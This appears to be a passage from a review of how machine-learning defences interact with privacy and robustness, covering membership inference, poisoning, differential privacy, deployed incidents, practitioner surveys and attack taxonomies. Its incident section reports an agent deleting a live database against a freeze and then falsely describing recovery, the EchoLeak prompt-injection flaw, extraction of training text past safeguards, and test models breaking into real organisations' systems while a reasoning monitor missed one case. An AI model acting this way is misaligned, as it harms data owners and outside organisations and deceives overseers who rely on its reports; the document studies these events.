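Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, can also make their training data easier to identify. They used photographs of 38 people's faces (Yale Face), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10, and motion readings from phones that people carried while walking, sitting or lying down.

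The attacker called a record a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. In a second version, the attacker first altered the record to try to fool the model, then read the confidence. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table compares ordinary training with the most common form of adversarial training, and its last column gives the result of the better attack.

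| Data | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 98.3% → 96.7% | 2.9% → 77.6% | 55.9% → 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.2% → 90.9% | 4.1% → 68.1% | 57.1% → 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% → 87.3% | 0% → 46.6% | 57.4% → 75.7% |
| Phone readings | 96.6% → 92.5% | 29.7% → 73.8% | 55.4% → 60.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network leaks membership information because it withstood attacks on 96.1 per cent of its training images but on only 46.6 per cent of new ones. Someone who altered each image and answered "member" whenever the network still classified it correctly would be right for 96.1 per cent of members and 53.4 per cent of non-members, or 74.7 per cent overall, which is almost the success rate of the best membership attack.

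Song and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps the network's answer steady in a small region around each training image, which gives each image more influence over the trained network. To test this, they removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained. Removing an image changed the adversarially trained network's confidence on that image more than it changed the ordinary network's.

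Adversarial training can also increase privacy leakage much more than it increases robustness. When the developers adversarially altered half the CIFAR-10 training images, the model's accuracy on altered inputs was 43.2 per cent, and guesses about whether an image was in the training set were correct 67.2 per cent of the time. Altering all the training images raised the model's accuracy on altered inputs by 3.4 percentage points and the accuracy of the membership guesses by 8.5 points.

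These figures assume an attacker who knows the best threshold. They are also averages, and Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, warn that averages can hide a high risk to particular records.

### Robust networks that leak less

Some robust networks in the same experiments leaked less than ordinary ones. Song and colleagues also tried three training methods that come with robustness certificates. On Fashion-MNIST, one of these methods produced a network that classified 78.4 per cent of altered images correctly. Membership guesses against it were right 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 89.9 per cent on training images and 86.3 per cent on new ones, so it had not fitted its training data closely. On Yale Face, where the same method fitted the training images almost perfectly,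 membership guesses were right 76.1 per cent of the time.

Song and colleagues then added a penalty to adversarial training for treating altered and unaltered images differently. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on altered images rose from 68.1 to 78.7 per cent and correct membership guesses fell from 64.5 to 51.5 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four points. On Yale Face, the penalty also improved both measures, but the network still leaked more membership information than one with ordinary training.

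Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between privacy and robustness is fundamental. The exceptions in their results suggest that the leak comes from robustness that holds on the training images but not on new ones, so a method that closes this gap should improve both. More training data should help too. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a review of such side effects, cites a proof that a larger training set reduces this leak. It also cites experiments in which larger networks made the leak worse.

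### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An adversary can also poison a model to learn about records other people contributed. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) measured how much poisoning strengthens ordinary privacy attacks. The percentages below are the shares of true cases that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| What the adversary wants to learn | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
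|---|---|---|
| Whether a CIFAR-10 image was in the training data | 7% | 59% |
| Whether an image from a similar set with 100 classes was in the training data | 22% | 69% |
| Which people in a demographic data set are women | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversary added eight records per target to a training set of about 25,000. The language models were small versions of GPT-2 trained on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text. The adversary attacking them could also influence the words before the secret, and gained less without that ability.

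Poisoning did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Among the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify, the detection rate rose from 0.1 per cent, which is no better than chance, to 43 per cent. Among the easiest 5 per cent, it was already 73 per cent and hardly changed. People therefore can't rely on having a typical record to protect them, and an audit of typical records in an unpoisoned model may badly understate the risk.

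The result also matters for hospitals that train a model together using cryptographic protocols, which hide each hospital's patient records and reveal only the finished model. A dishonest hospital can follow the protocol exactly but choose harmful data. In a simulation where one of two parties did so, the share of the other party's records that an attack could identify rose from 9 to 16 per cent. In such a protocol, the extra leak would come entirely from what the model had learned.

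Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy would prevent the attack, because its guarantee holds for every data set, including a poisoned one. They did not test this, but the definition of pure differential privacy implies that the share of members an attack identifies is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an attack can identify at most 0.74 per cent of members. A detection rate of 59 per cent at the same false-positive rate would require $\varepsilon$ above about 6.4.

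Researchers tested a less demanding measure, a cap on how much loss any one record can contribute during training. A moderate cap removed most of the advantage that poisoning gave to membership attacks on particular targets, but attacks without poisoning still worked. A very tight cap brought attacks without poisoning close to chance, but reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent. Even then, poisoning could triple the attack's detection rate.

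Defending integrity can also weaken privacy. A common defence against poisoning removes unusual records from the training data. Duddu and colleagues report that when developers remove the records a model has memorised and retrain it, the model memorises other records, and their owners become easier to identify.

### Private training and altered inputs

Researchers disagree about whether differentially private training makes a network easier to fool. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that in some settings privately trained networks were more vulnerable than ordinary ones. Duddu and colleagues give two likely reasons from the experiments they reviewed. Private training leaves the training images closer to the boundary between right and wrong answers and makes the loss change less smoothly as the input changes.

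*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) reports the same tendency across a wide range of privacy settings and explains why some earlier tests had suggested the opposite. In certain settings, private training only obstructs the attacker's search, as many broken defences had done. To avoid this problem, the researchers altered images to fool one network and tested them on another. Images altered to fool ordinary networks fooled private ones more often than the reverse.

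Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, obtained the opposite result. They took a network pretrained on public images and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 2$). It classified 90 per cent of ordinary images correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, it classified 69 per cent correctly, 16 points more than its non-private counterpart. That limit is half the one on RobustBench's main list, and the counterpart had received no adversarial training, so private training is not a substitute for a purpose-built defence. According to Bu and Zhang, the outcome depends on the settings of the training algorithm, pretraining on public data, and the choice of private algorithm.

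A theoretical analysis from March 2026 helps to reconcile these findings. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, studied small image networks whose filters each have $d$ weights. After $T$ training steps with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the network has picked up meaningless patterns from the noise, and these add an error under attack proportional to

$$\sqrt{T}\, d\, \sigma.$$

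For a fixed privacy guarantee, $\sigma$ has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the error grows in proportion to $Td$. Doubling either the number of steps $T$ or the filter size $d$ doubles the error, which helps explain why tuning and model size matter. Pretraining can help because the network already has useful features before private training adds noise, and it may need fewer noisy steps. But Xu and Chen also prove that the benefit shrinks as the public data become less like the private data, so a hospital that pretrains on holiday photographs and then trains privately on X-rays may gain little.

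The analysis covers only two-layer networks and data of moderate dimension, so it can't establish what happens in large models. Duddu and colleagues list Bu and Zhang's result as an exception and call for more work on when private training and robustness are compatible.

A developer could try to get both robustness and privacy by combining adversarial training with differential privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that this takes a lot of time and memory. Adversarial training makes several altered copies of each record, and the developer has to process them all and account for the privacy loss from using them.

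### Privacy, reliability and chance

Kulynych's doctoral thesis, *Challenging the Assumptions* (2023), describes how differentially private training makes a model behave similarly on training data and new data, so its developer can trust what they see during training. For any property scored from 0 to 1, the average difference between the two cannot exceed the limit that differential privacy sets on an adversary's advantage in the membership game. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that limit is 0.46, or 46 percentage points. Kulynych shows that the two quantities are equivalent, since an adversary can use any difference in a model's behaviour on training and new records to tell them apart. Song and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a gap of 49.5 points between its robustness on training images and on new ones, more than any training method with $\varepsilon = 1$ could produce on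 average.

When Kulynych added random noise, an ingredient of private training, to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the robustness gap fell from about 30 points to under 10. A small amount of noise also improved accuracy on altered new images, while larger amounts reduced it. The method gave no privacy guarantee because, unlike private training, it did not limit each record's influence.

Private training can improve accuracy for the group on which a model performs worst. Kulynych divided a set of celebrity photographs into four groups by sex and hair colour. A standard method that samples small groups more often achieved 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst-performing group, while a private version of it achieved 86.0 per cent. The best non-private method reached 89.0 per cent. Without such sampling, private training tends to widen the differences in accuracy between groups.

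The noise also reduces reliability by making some individual decisions depend on chance. If a bank trains a credit model twice on the same data with the same privacy guarantee, the two models may be equally accurate overall, yet one may approve an applicant whom the other rejects, only because the random noise differed. The bank would not notice this if it checked only average accuracy. Kulynych found that such disagreements became more common as privacy increased, in every task and type of model tested, and that they affected some groups more than others.

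### Is there a common cause?

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie most of these side effects. They list factors such as training set size, model size and the distance from training records to the decision boundary, and note how each varies with the strength of a defence and the severity of a risk. If a factor varies in the same direction with both, this suggests that the defence makes the risk worse.

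The factors often imply opposite effects. Four of the six factors shared by adversarial training and membership inference suggest that adversarial training should reduce the leak, contrary to most experiments. The method gives the right answer only if an expert decides that another factor, how differently the model responds to training records and new ones, matters most. Duddu and colleagues used the method to predict two side effects that nobody had studied, both involving fairness or explanations of a model's decisions, and then confirmed them. The method helps researchers choose what to test, but they still need experiments to determine the effect.

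### The results beside the theorems

The table lists the pairs that researchers have tested, including some from earlier sections.

| Change | Effect | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership privacy usually worse | Image and phone-sensor classifiers | Strong where the network fits its training data closely; clear exceptions |
| Adversarial training | Accuracy worse in fog, better in most noise | Image classifiers | Good for photographs; the digit network differed |
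| Poisoning | Other people's privacy worse | Image and demographic classifiers, small language models | Strong in these settings |
| Removing unusual records | Privacy of remaining records worse | Classifiers | Moderate |
| Private training | Robustness to altered inputs better or worse | Image classifiers | Conflicting; depends on tuning and pretraining |
| Private training | Resistance to poisoning better or unchanged | Classifiers | Proved for a few records; experiments disputed |
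| Private training | Behaviour on new data closer to training | Classifiers | Proved, with supporting experiments |
| Private training | Decisions vary more between training runs | Classifiers | Good, but mainly from one thesis |
| Private training | Accuracy worse | Language models | Strong at present model sizes |

The results in the table are consistent with the proof that a model can meet one objective and fail another. The proof is about which models can exist, while the experiments cover only models that current training methods produce. A training method can damage privacy while improving robustness, even if another method would improve both.

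At $\varepsilon = 1$, the differential privacy guarantee against ten poisoned records is already too weak to be useful for most classifiers, so it cannot explain why some private models resist hundreds of them. Duddu and colleagues cite a study that attributes this resistance to the training settings.

The theorems showing that private and robust estimation are nearly equivalent concern corrupted training data. They therefore don't conflict with experiments in which private networks are easily fooled by photographs altered after training.

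Even for corrupted training data, the link between privacy and robustness may not extend to deep networks. A private estimator gains robustness from privacy only if it almost never fails on clean data. To tolerate corruption of 1 per cent of 50,000 records at $\varepsilon = 2$, it would need a failure probability below $e^{-1000}$, or about one in $10^{434}$. Hopkins and colleagues note that the best private estimators often have extremely low failure rates, but that most of those fast enough to run do not. A neural network that misreads a particular image after one training run in a hundred fails far too often to meet this requirement.

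The theorems also compare the smallest errors that any method could guarantee. Even when two problems are equally hard in this sense, a particular algorithm can handle one well and the other badly, and developers of neural networks use algorithms that have not been proved close to the best. Hopkins and colleagues claim the equivalence only for "nice enough" estimation problems, such as finding the mean of a bell-shaped distribution. Their conversion from robust to private estimators also requires counting how many records would have to change to produce each answer. Nobody could compute that count directly for a neural network, because it would mean retraining the network on far too many alternative data sets.

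## Incidents in deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

In an experiment, researchers decide whether there is an adversary and what the adversary can do. When a deployed system fails, anyone who notices has to work this out afterwards from whatever records exist, and the failure may go unnoticed.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software in response to plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes and explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then falsely told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

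Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an agent that seemed capable in internal tests failed in deployment. This was clearly a reliability failure. In the older vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, it was also a loss of integrity, because the agent improperly altered stored data. But the integrity of the agent's learned behaviour was intact, because nobody had attacked the system or manipulated the agent.

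Ordinary monitoring shows quickly that a database is missing. A success rate measured beforehand would have given little warning of such a rare failure.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures restrict what the agent can do, whereas the freeze had evidently relied on the agent to obey it. They would limit the damage from such a deletion whether the agent made it by accident or an attacker ordered it through prompt injection.

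### A flaw in an office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported that attackers could have used the flaw to make Copilot send them sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft rated it critical and patched it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

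The official record of EchoLeak, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, gives the flaw's possible harm in its title, information disclosure, and its cause in the technical category, "injection". The cause was an integrity failure, since an outsider could change what the assistant did, and the harm would have been to privacy and confidentiality.

EchoLeak was a demonstrated flaw with no known thefts. Three days after the vulnerability record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", meaning it had no evidence of real attacks. It also noted that attackers could automate the exploit and rated the potential technical impact as "total".

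The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because Copilot could have kept answering questions correctly, with normal uptime and response times, during a successful attack. To notice a theft, a company would have needed to check what data Copilot was sending out and to whom.

### Training text recovered from commercial models

Researchers have acted as adversaries to test whether commercial language models reveal their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) first gave ordinary prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from known web text. The share was 0.85 per cent for a closely related model not trained for conversation.

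ChatGPT was less private than this suggested. The researchers found a kind of prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and produce copied text about 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained real details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, that also appeared in their collection of web text.

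The usual test for memorisation would have missed most of this. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, it completed only 3.5 per cent correctly. The VaultGemma team used a similar test, but such tests are more informative for models that have not been trained to converse. The attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model that Nasr and colleagues tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

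Later safeguards did not end the problem. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, supplying only a short opening passage from each book. They then counted the words in passages that matched the original almost exactly and in the right order, ignoring any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

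| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures are not a fair ranking. In most experiments they recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of four books, two of them still in copyright. They notified the companies in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some systems.

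A provider that monitored its customers' requests might have noticed more than 5,000 attempts on GPT-4.1. It would have had much less evidence with Gemini and Grok, which complied immediately. The provider would not have seen an error in any of these cases, because the models were producing fluent text as usual.

Both audits show that outputs can reveal training text, but neither documents harm to a particular person. The text of a famous novel is not secret, and the personal details that Nasr and colleagues confirmed had already appeared on the public web, though revealing them could still harm someone who had since taken the page down. The Harry Potter result is also poor evidence of whether a model would memorise a private letter that appeared once in its training data, because popular books probably appear many times and are therefore easier to memorise.

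### Models that broke into outside systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

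In the tests, each model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. In four runs, it obtained passwords and similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
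- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped after its written reasoning concluded that the target was real.

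In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

These incidents are hard to classify by adversary. No outsider had poisoned the training data, changed the models' parameters or planted instructions, so they do not count as integrity failures. They fit the definition of a reliability failure better, because an accidental fault triggered them.

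But the models searched for weaknesses and tried other routes when they got stuck, as a human intruder would. The organisations they entered suffered real security breaches, and in the Opus 4.7 case the model also deleted records. The same event was therefore both a reliability failure for Anthropic and an attack on its victims. Calling it only a reliability failure leaves out the attack, which is the most alarming part.

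Anthropic also changed its assessment. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

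The revised view rests partly on experiments in which researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when given clearer evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 proceeded with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A mistaken belief about the environment therefore explains little of Mythos 5's behaviour. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the incidents but would not have reduced the model's tendency to take such actions.

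A separate case also suggests that the misconfiguration was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had deliberately given it access.

Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by late July, and neither had noticed the intrusions. When Anthropic later tested its monitoring tools on the first three incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

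Most of these details come from Anthropic. The Axios news report *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also relies on the company's post. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate.

### What incident counts miss

Of these failures, only the Replit deletion was discovered without anyone looking for it. Counts of AI incidents include only what someone noticed and reported, so they can miss failures that nobody looks for.

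*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) classified all 874 entries that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. The database is a public collection of harms and near-harms from deployed AI systems, with links to news coverage. Two researchers labelled each entry and could give it several labels.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
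| Unreliable or brittle model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Poor data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Problems in pretraining data | 4 | 0.5% |

The table only roughly separates accidents from attacks. "Malicious use" covers both attempts to steal a model's training data and the use of a working model to produce harmful content. In the second case, the model may be the attacker's tool rather than the target.

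Gao and colleagues point out that the database reflects what users see, so failures involving data are under-reported. Bystanders can see a car run a red light, but someone whose medical record leaks through a chatbot may never find out. A backdoor may produce no visible failure until someone uses the trigger, and it may not produce one even then.

Uneven reporting could make leaks look rare even if they were as common as visible malfunctions. Suppose that models cause 1,000 of each, and that people report half of the malfunctions but only 2 per cent of the leaks. The database would then contain 500 malfunctions and 20 leaks, a ratio of 25 to 1, which is close to the actual ratio in the table of about 24 to 1. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the count cannot establish that leaks are rare.

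Entries can also be wrong about widely noticed incidents. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has a summary marked as AI-generated and a classification that cites permanent data loss, but Fortune reported that Lemkin had recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's entry includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), under a heading that refers to "loss of production data" without mentioning the recovery. Anyone who added up harms from such entries would overstate the harm from this incident.

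Developers' ranking of the risks differs from how often each risk appears in the incident database. Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 people who build software with existing AI models, recruited through an online research platform. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave data leaks an average importance of 4.55 and unreliable behaviour 4.27. Irresponsible use received the lowest score, 4.21. Because irresponsible use accounts for nearly a third of the incidents, Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. The same reasoning would imply that developers worry too much about leaks, but that conclusion would be wrong if most leaks go unreported.

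### What practitioners count as an attack

Surveys of people who build or protect these systems could reveal incidents that the press never reports. The value of these surveys depends on whether respondents can distinguish an attack on a model's learned behaviour from a conventional security breach or from poor performance.

In an early study, Microsoft researchers interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). All 28 organisations considered the security of AI systems important, but most attention still went to conventional threats. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," one security analyst said. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their models.

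Some security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits such as TensorFlow were already hardened against attacks on models. That would be a reasonable expectation of a mature encryption library, but a machine learning toolkit can work as designed and still train a model that is easy to fool. Kumar and colleagues asked only about malicious attacks, so their interviews don't show whether respondents could distinguish attacks from accidents. Ten of the organisations they interviewed were cybersecurity firms, and none were start-ups.

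Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) examined this confusion more directly in 15 interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Practitioners often mixed up attacks on machine learning with threats and defences that had little to do with it. They also thought about the security of whole workflows, while most academic researchers study single models. This wider view has merit, because in both the Replit and EchoLeak cases the damage depended on what the surrounding system allowed the model to access.

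*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative survey, an anonymous questionnaire completed by 139 practitioners. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and online communities. Of the respondents, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, but only about a third reported knowledge of security. Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent) said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, but their descriptions show that this figure means little by itself.

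| What the 24 respondents described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on a learned model | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to a model | 6 |
| A conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five attacks on models are not all clear cases. In two, self-driving vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The most detailed account came from a company whose partner had employees labelling its training data. The employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Another respondent, answering a later question, described "something kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be a badly configured filter. The training data contained too much of one family of malware, and the new model performed worse than the old one.

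Respondents also disagreed about what counts as a security problem. Six considered altered inputs a relevant threat but not a security issue, and one suggested that overfitting might be the cause. Before naming any attacks, the researchers asked about the most pressing security challenge, and respondents mentioned conventional security problems 35 times and attacks on models 21 times. The largest group of answers, 52, concerned data, and many of these were too vague to show whether respondents were worried about theft, privacy or poor quality.

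To check how carefully people were answering, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in which altered training data deletes the finished model. Respondents correctly rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The survey therefore gives good evidence that practitioners mix these categories, but much weaker evidence of how common attacks are. Like the incident database, it covers only attacks that someone noticed.

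Gao and colleagues found similar mixing in interviews with 16 developers. When asked about safety, one developer listed data theft, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, racist outputs, invented facts and bugs copied from AI-written code. More testing on typical inputs could reduce the invented facts but do little about the theft, though a single list may be practical for a developer who has to prevent all of these problems.

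Training in security may help people recognise the difference. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals online and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models. A machine learning background made no significant difference. The sample is too small to settle the matter. The researchers also ran six such tests, for which a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. The two results for a security background, at 0.017 and 0.035, would not meet that threshold, but one of the two for a privacy background, at 0.001, would.

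Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Their examples again ranged from private data entering a model to weak encryption in embedded devices. Kakkad and colleagues also had 15 students do two exercises on poisoning a model. Afterwards, more of the students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students and professionals answered different questions, so the study cannot show which group is better at distinguishing the threats. The researchers recruited some of the professionals through a conference in 2023, so their answers may be a poor guide to practice in 2026.

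## How researchers, standards and laws draw the lines

Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers mostly agree that extracting information differs from changing a system's behaviour, but they use "robustness", "integrity" and "security" in conflicting ways. Practitioners who confuse attacks on models with conventional breaches or bugs therefore could not resolve the confusion by looking up the definitions.

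Three cases show the differences. In the first, someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a car's network classifies the sign as a speed limit sign, although nobody has tampered with the network. In the second, a backdoor in the network causes the same mistake. In the third, an adversary recovers a patient's medical record by querying a hospital's model.

### Four taxonomies of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins. It calls attacks causative if they influence the training data and exploratory if they only probe or study the trained model. An integrity attack gets spam or intrusions past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. For example, an attacker might make a detector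 reject so many legitimate connections that its administrator switches it off.

These definitions suit filters better than cars. A missed stop sign counts as an integrity failure if stop signs are the items the network must catch. But a sticker that makes a car brake once at a harmless sign fits neither category, because nothing bad got through and one false alarm does not make a system unusable. The scheme also has no category for the leaked record, although Barreno and colleagues mention attacks that make a model reveal information about its internal state.

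In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues added privacy to the traditional triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They defined an integrity attack as one that makes a model produce outputs of the adversary's choosing, including false positives such as a face recognition system accepting the wrong person. They found that attacks on integrity and availability often use the same methods. For example, an altered image could make a car accelerate past a sign, which violates integrity, or stop suddenly on a motorway and block the traffic behind it, which is a loss of availability.

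Papernot and colleagues also exclude some leaks from their analysis. For example, they treat the theft of patient records from the computer that trains a model as an ordinary access control problem, because the theft does not depend on machine learning. It becomes a machine learning problem if an adversary recovers the same records from the model's answers.

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists availability, integrity and privacy as attackers' objectives, and adds misuse for models that generate text or images. Misuse means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's outputs, for instance by prompting a chatbot to give instructions it should withhold. "Privacy" in this taxonomy also covers theft of the model's weights, which traditional security taxonomies would class as a breach of confidentiality. One technique can serve several objectives. For example,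 an attacker could use a backdoor in a language model to corrupt its answers, extract private data or switch off its restrictions.

Only Zhang and colleagues' scheme, of the four, separates robustness from integrity. The table shows how each scheme would classify the three cases.

| Scheme | Categories | Altered stop sign | Backdoor | Leaked medical record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Integrity, availability | Integrity (exploratory) | Integrity (causative) | No category |
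| Papernot and colleagues | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, privacy | Integrity | Integrity | Confidentiality and privacy |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability, integrity, privacy; misuse for generative models | Integrity | Integrity | Privacy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Robustness, integrity, privacy | Robustness | Integrity | Privacy |

All four schemes treat the backdoor as an integrity violation, and the three later ones recognise the leak as a separate problem. They disagree only about the sign. Even Zhang and colleagues place manipulated inputs under integrity when they translate their scheme into the traditional triad. The distinction between disclosure and manipulation therefore has wide support, but separating robustness from integrity is mainly a matter of convenience.

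This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be, because Papernot and colleagues extended earlier threat models, and Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify existing work. The taxonomies also cannot show whether reliability is a separate goal, because they classify only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy.

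### Reliability and robustness in the standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, covers both accidents and attacks. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced". Many of its definitions come from a vocabulary of trustworthiness published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

In the framework, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness, which the framework discusses alongside accuracy and reliability, is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, and a resilient one can withstand unexpected adverse events and return to normal. The framework lists adversarial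 examples and data poisoning among the common security concerns. Whether the car can recognise a stop sign is therefore a matter of robustness if fog obscures the sign and of security if an attacker has altered it.

Privacy has a much wider meaning in the framework than in the membership game. The framework describes it as the norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, including people's control over how others use facts about them. A company that trains a model on medical records without the patients' consent could violate privacy in this sense even if the model meets a strict limit on membership inference.

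ISO and IEC also publish a general vocabulary of AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022). It defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Read literally, "any circumstances" includes every possible attack, and no useful image classifier meets that standard. "A variety of circumstances" is achievable, but a supplier could meet it by testing only in rain and fog. Neither wording specifies a perturbation set or whether to measure average or worst-case performance, so a buyer whose contract promises a "robust" model still has to ask what the supplier tested.

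NIST's documents use "robustness" in different senses. Vassilev and colleagues adopt the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness, but they also describe robustness as the ability to withstand the security and privacy challenges they study. This second meaning covers nearly everything the framework puts under security.

### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that decide university admissions or assess creditworthiness. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

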